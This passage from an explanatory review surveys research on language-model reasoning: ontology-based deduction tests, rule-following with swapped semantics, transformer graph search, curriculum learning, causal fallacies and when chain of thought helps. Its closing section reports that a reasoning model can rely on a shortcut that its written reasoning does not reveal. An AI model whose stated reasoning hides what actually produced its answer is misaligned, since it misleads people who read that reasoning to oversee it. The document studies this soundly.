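InstructGPT did much better with true ontologies than with invented words, and its accuracy with true ontologies did not fall when the number of hops rose from three to five. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using what it already knew to skip steps. It did slightly worse with false ontologies than with invented words.

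The advantage of true ontologies may have another cause. Saparov and He drew them from only three hand-written lists, whereas the program generated the others at random. They also say they produced all the examples in a prompt independently and in the same way. If so, at least one of the eight worked examples would nearly always have used the same ontology as the test question, and the model could have picked up some of the facts from that example.

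Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote twelve questions about each, and made ten copies of each text with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the required reasoning the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real texts and 92.30% with the invented ones. Familiar content thus still helps a much stronger model, but only by a few points.

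When the models failed a reasoning question about an invented text, they gave the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, depending on the model, so they were not simply recalling the real answers. Tighidet and colleagues also tested texts in which only some of the names and numbers were invented. Accuracy was lowest when about half were invented and partly recovered when all of them were. A text that contradicts familiar facts therefore seems harder than one about unfamiliar things, which fits the small difference between false and fictional ontologies in PrOntoQA.

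Recent models readily accept a single false premise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the false statement came after the model's own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. But a model can follow a false statement in this way by repeating it, without drawing any conclusion from it.

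Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested such conclusions with 160 short arguments. One valid argument goes from "All mammals walk" and "Whales are mammals" to the false conclusion that whales walk. They compared each model's accuracy on arguments where logic and plausibility agree with its accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. The gap was under two points for the strongest of their 14 models and as large as 46.9 points for weaker ones. Some of that gap may come from a tendency to reject arguments of every kind rather than from belief. The paper's counts imply that about three quarters of the conflicting arguments were valid and about three quarters of the others were invalid, partly because it classed conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so a model with that tendency would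 do worse on the conflicting arguments.

Rules can be harder for language models to apply than facts, and how the rules are written matters. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle game Baba Is You, where players can change the rules, for example to make lava safe. They measured how much more probability a model gave to the move the current rule allows than to the move suggested by a word's usual meaning, so a negative score means the model favored the usual meaning. Llama-3 70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in English and +0.29 when they were in code. With English rules, it did worse than the smaller 8B version. These are older open models, and the test measured their next-word predictions, not written reasoning.

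The most detailed test of supplied rules uses computer programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked them to predict the final values of its variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. Another replaced those symbols with rare ones from an ancient script, so the models had no earlier meaning to override. The table gives accuracy on short programs written by people (median 19 lines).

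| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

For every model here except Gemini, swapped meanings were harder than unfamiliar symbols. In a separate test, most models could match individual rules to their descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main obstacle, but it did affect how well some models applied the rules. QwQ's accuracy on swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7% when the rules were written in a second, more fine-grained notation. Chain of thought raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 75% with the usual meanings but made no difference with swapped ones.

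Gemini's near-perfect score shows that a model can follow rules that contradict its training, at least in short programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped symbols. Length alone caused many of these failures, but the conflicting meanings clearly added to them.

A simpler task from the same group partly separates the two problems. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had models predict only whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as division by zero, and which rule any error broke. The models no longer had to report the result of a long calculation, but they still did especially badly when the rules changed the usual meanings. All were open coding models, so the result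 may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

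## Do larger models and longer reasoning remove these weaknesses?

PrOntoQA questions require a model to look only one step ahead, so they are a poor test of whether language models can search. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, including He He, tested this directly in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) by training small transformers on search problems whose difficulty they could control. They wanted to know whether earlier failures came from too little data, too small a model or the transformer design itself.

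### Proof search as finding a path

One can draw a set of "if A, then B" rules as a graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each rule. Proving a goal then means finding a path of arrows from a known fact to the goal. In an example from the paper, Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. Two paths lead away from the starting fact:

mammal → has fur → sheds

mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver

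Both first steps are valid, and only the second arrow on each path shows which one leads to the goal. The lookahead is therefore 2. In general it is

L = min{ |P|, max |S_i| },

where |P| is the number of steps from the start to the goal and |S_i| is the length of each wrong path that leaves the start. A distant goal does not make a problem hard by itself. If the only wrong turn is a dead end after one step, the lookahead is 1, however long the proof is.

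For each problem, the model received the start, the goal and the arrows in random order, and had to name the next point on the path without writing anything first. This restriction also matters for chain of thought, because to be sure of avoiding a wrong turn, a model must do the search inside the network before it writes each step.

### Which training data taught the models to search?

Saparov and colleagues generated graphs in three ways. "Naive" graphs have arrows placed at random. Most have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and lookaheads above 6 almost never occur. In "star" graphs, chains of equal length lead out from the start. Every point except the start has exactly one incoming arrow, so a model that works backward from the goal has only one path to follow. In "balanced" graphs, all lookaheads are equally common. The wrong branches are at least as long as the right one, and extra points and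 arrows break up regularities like those in star graphs.

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on each kind of graph, using 883 million examples with up to 41 points. The model trained on naive graphs did poorly at longer lookaheads, including some it had occasionally seen. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. Only the model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three.

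Naive graphs lack both the long lookaheads and the protection against shortcuts that balanced graphs have, and the paper attributes the failure to the missing lookaheads. The star-trained model is better evidence about shortcuts, because it had seen long lookaheads and still did worse on graphs with a different structure.

Even with balanced training data, the model learned to search only to a limited depth. When trained on lookaheads up to 12, it also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none with larger lookaheads.

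### How the trained models search

To find out how the successful models worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights, which control how information moves between input positions, and measured the effect on the answer. They then traced which parts of the input each important operation depended on.

They concluded that the models search from every point at once. For each point, the network stores a set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. On a chain of eight steps, from point 1 to point 9, the ideal version works like this:

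- Layer 1 records single arrows, so point 1 has the set {1, 2}, point 2 has {2, 3}, and so on.
- Layer 2 merges {1, 2} with {2, 3}. Point 1 now reaches point 3.
- Layer 3 merges the set of point 1 with that of point 3, which already extends to point 5.
- Layer 4 merges the set of point 1 with that of point 5, which extends to point 9.

The distance covered doubles with each layer after the first, so four layers are enough for eight steps and five would be enough for sixteen. The right next step is the neighbor of the start that has a path to the goal. A network can also run the procedure backward, storing for each point the points that have a path to it, and one of the trained models mostly did so.

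The researchers found this path-merging algorithm in the trained models on almost all of the 2,000 problems they analyzed, but not in an untrained control network. The trained models did not always merge the largest sets available, because they had more layers than their training problems required. According to the paper, this is why the model trained up to lookahead 12 stopped at 14. It had learned a real search method, but only to about the depth its training required. The researchers also caution that the models may use other rules alongside this one on some problems.

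### Larger graphs, larger models and intermediate steps

The team trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of increasing maximum size, with 14 random starting points (seeds) for each size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero.

Larger models did not solve the problem. With graphs of up to 31 points, they reached an early plateau faster, but a model's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to get past the plateau. Models with a design closer to that of current language models gave similar results. When the arrows were written as English sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", small models also had more difficulty as the graphs grew.

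The researchers then let the models write out their search steps. In one version, the model had to name the next point to visit in a depth-first search. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, though not less computation. In another version, the model first selected a visited point with unexplored arrows, then named a new point that one of those arrows led to. It selected well but was poor at naming the new point in large graphs, and more parameters did not help.

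### Do these results apply to large pre-trained models?

Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training. They argued that because they had supplied practically unlimited, ideal data, their results estimated an upper bound on what transformers can learn. This argument is persuasive about data but not about the models, which were tiny and started from random weights. They themselves suggested that much larger models might behave differently, and that curriculum learning, which moves from easy problems to hard ones, might help.

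Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that the benefit of model size depends on the graph. Each model learned one fixed graph without being shown its arrows. The training examples gave two points and whether a path led from the first to the second. In a "grid" graph, each point has coordinates, and a path exists whenever no coordinate decreases. For example, (2, 3) leads to (4, 3) but not to (1, 5). On two-dimensional grids with 100 points, accuracy on new pairs was nearly perfect and improved with model size. On 100 points split into ten separate chains, larger models did no better. Accuracy on ten chains did improve when the chains were longer, rising from about 60% with 50 points in total to nearly 100% with 200 or more.

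This limits the 2024 conclusion about model size but doesn't contradict the one about search, because on a grid a model can answer by comparing coordinates, without following a path.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), from Saparov's group at Purdue, provides a more direct test, starting from pre-trained models. The models read rules in English and named the next step of a proof directly. Whenever a model reached 98% accuracy, the researchers raised the maximum lookahead and added more invented category names. With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, reached 98% on problems with lookaheads up to 256, compared with about 45% without it. Up to lookahead 128, the model learned the task either way, but the curriculum needed less computation.

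Larger models now did better as well. The table shows results for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. The ceilings are estimates from curves fitted to each model's progress.

| Model | Lookahead reached with equal computation | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | no estimate |
| Pythia-410M | 44 | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 58 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 94 | 235 |

The ceiling for the 1.4-billion-parameter model is fairly well supported, because longer training took it to 75 and the last five steps used about 42% of its computation. The largest model had reached only 133 when training stopped, so its ceiling is more speculative.

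Qwen3-0.6B reached lookahead 35 when it started from random weights, and the pre-trained version reached it with about 117 times less computation. The 2024 "upper bound" was therefore too low for pre-trained models.

The two studies did not use equally hard graphs, however. In the 2026 study, the deepest problems contain only the correct chain and one wrong chain, which makes them stars with two arms. More arms slowed learning. With the same computation, the model reached a lookahead of 128 with two arms, 72 with three and 64 with four.

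Some of the skill carried over to other tests. Huang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-1.7B in the same way, and it did better than a version trained without the curriculum on 11 of 14 reasoning tests. Eight of those gains were statistically significant. On a deeper version of PrOntoQA, the score rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, which is still poor for true-or-false questions. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

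### A mistaken inference that grew with model size

He He's group found another weakness, in causal inference, that persisted in larger models. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer causes that no text states outright. They invented 100 events, decided which caused which, and fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 36,000 short passages about them. The passages described only the order of events, where they happened, or what would have happened otherwise. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation.

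The models first learned a shortcut based on word order. When every training sentence named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y", the 7-billion-parameter model inferred the right cause in 92.59% of cases if the test sentence also named X first. Its accuracy fell to 1.85% if the test sentence was "Y is caused by X". Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Reversing the order in a tenth of the training sentences reduced the effect, much as counterexamples reduced reliance on word overlap.

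When the order was fully mixed, the 7-billion-parameter model recognized in 76.85% of cases that a later event had not caused an earlier one, compared with 50% for guessing. It inferred the cause from statements such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened" in only 28.70% of cases, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Larger models did no better than chance at this.

The models also tended to conclude that an earlier event had caused a later one merely because it came first (the post hoc fallacy), and this tendency grew with model size. The test probably overstates the fault, though, because "cannot tell" was not an option and the earlier event really was the cause in every test pair, so the models' conclusion was unsupported but not false. Fine-tuning on explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others reduced the tendency, even for pairs that those statements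 left out.

### How well do the models of 2026 reason?

Leading models no longer show the failures that Saparov and He recorded in 2022. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) classes PrOntoQA as highly saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. A later version with six deduction rules adds proof by cases and proof by contradiction, as described in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025). On SAT-Bench, a harder logic test with 525 questions, *SAT-RL* (2026) reports 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but 56.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

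Models also write machine-checkable proofs about software, such as proofs that a program is free of certain security flaws. Because a proof checker rejects faulty attempts, a finished proof does not show how often the model made mistakes before producing it.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou built ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which a program checks proofs written in a very simple formal language. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. As of May 2026, no model had solved the hardest tasks. The checker overlooks small notation errors and reports the first real error, so researchers can distinguish bad plans from bad execution. Leading models often had a good plan but made mistakes carrying it out. InstructGPT had shown the opposite pattern on PrOntoQA, where its steps were mostly sound but it chose poorly among the possible steps.

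Models that write at length can still fail at search. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, on path-finding problems posed both as graphs and as English rules. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, even the best models of the time failed abruptly at modest lookaheads, before reaching their output limits. Raising those limits alone would therefore not have helped them, though newer models may get further.

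### When does writing out the reasoning help?

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that written reasoning can make a model worse on problems that need many steps. They generated over 23 million logical statements with proofs and fine-tuned open models to judge whether a statement was true. Some models learned to write the proof before answering, and others to answer directly. They trained all the models on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones.

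Writing the proof usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. When the statements were similar and the proofs long, answering directly worked better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The models that wrote proofs made fewer misjudgments but often failed to finish. In one group of similar statements, the question is effectively whether a statement appears in a list, which a model can check without a proof.

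These models learned by imitating proofs from a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. Commercial reasoning models learn by trial and error which ways of reasoning succeed, so they may not have the same trouble.

The steps a model writes can also become a source of shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to work out expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One model saw everything written so far, while a "recursive" model saw only the part it was working on and the answers to smaller parts.

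The ordinary and recursive models were both at least 99.6% accurate on problems no longer than those in training. The ordinary model's accuracy fell to 79.0% when the written work was up to a quarter longer, and to 24.5% when it was between a quarter and a half longer. The recursive model's accuracy was 99.3% in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the ordinary model having access to all the earlier text, which lets it use accidental patterns there. For example, it can copy an intermediate result that happened to equal the final answer in training. He He's group studied the same problem in sentence pairs, but here the misleading feature is in the model's own writing.

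### Does the written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

A correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are sound. When Tong and colleagues checked their models' proofs by computer, they found invalid proofs that ended in the right label. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote a faulty inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when it was presented alone, so the error did not always come from an inability to identify the inference as faulty. Even the strongest models showed this inconsistency.

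Reasoning steps that look sound may also leave out what produced the answer. Wang and colleagues showed that a trained reasoning model can rely on a shortcut that its written reasoning does not reveal. A step-by-step check like PrOntoQA's would catch an invalid inference, but it cannot show that the model used the written steps to reach its answer. This matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to learn what the model relied on, though it hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model arrived at it.
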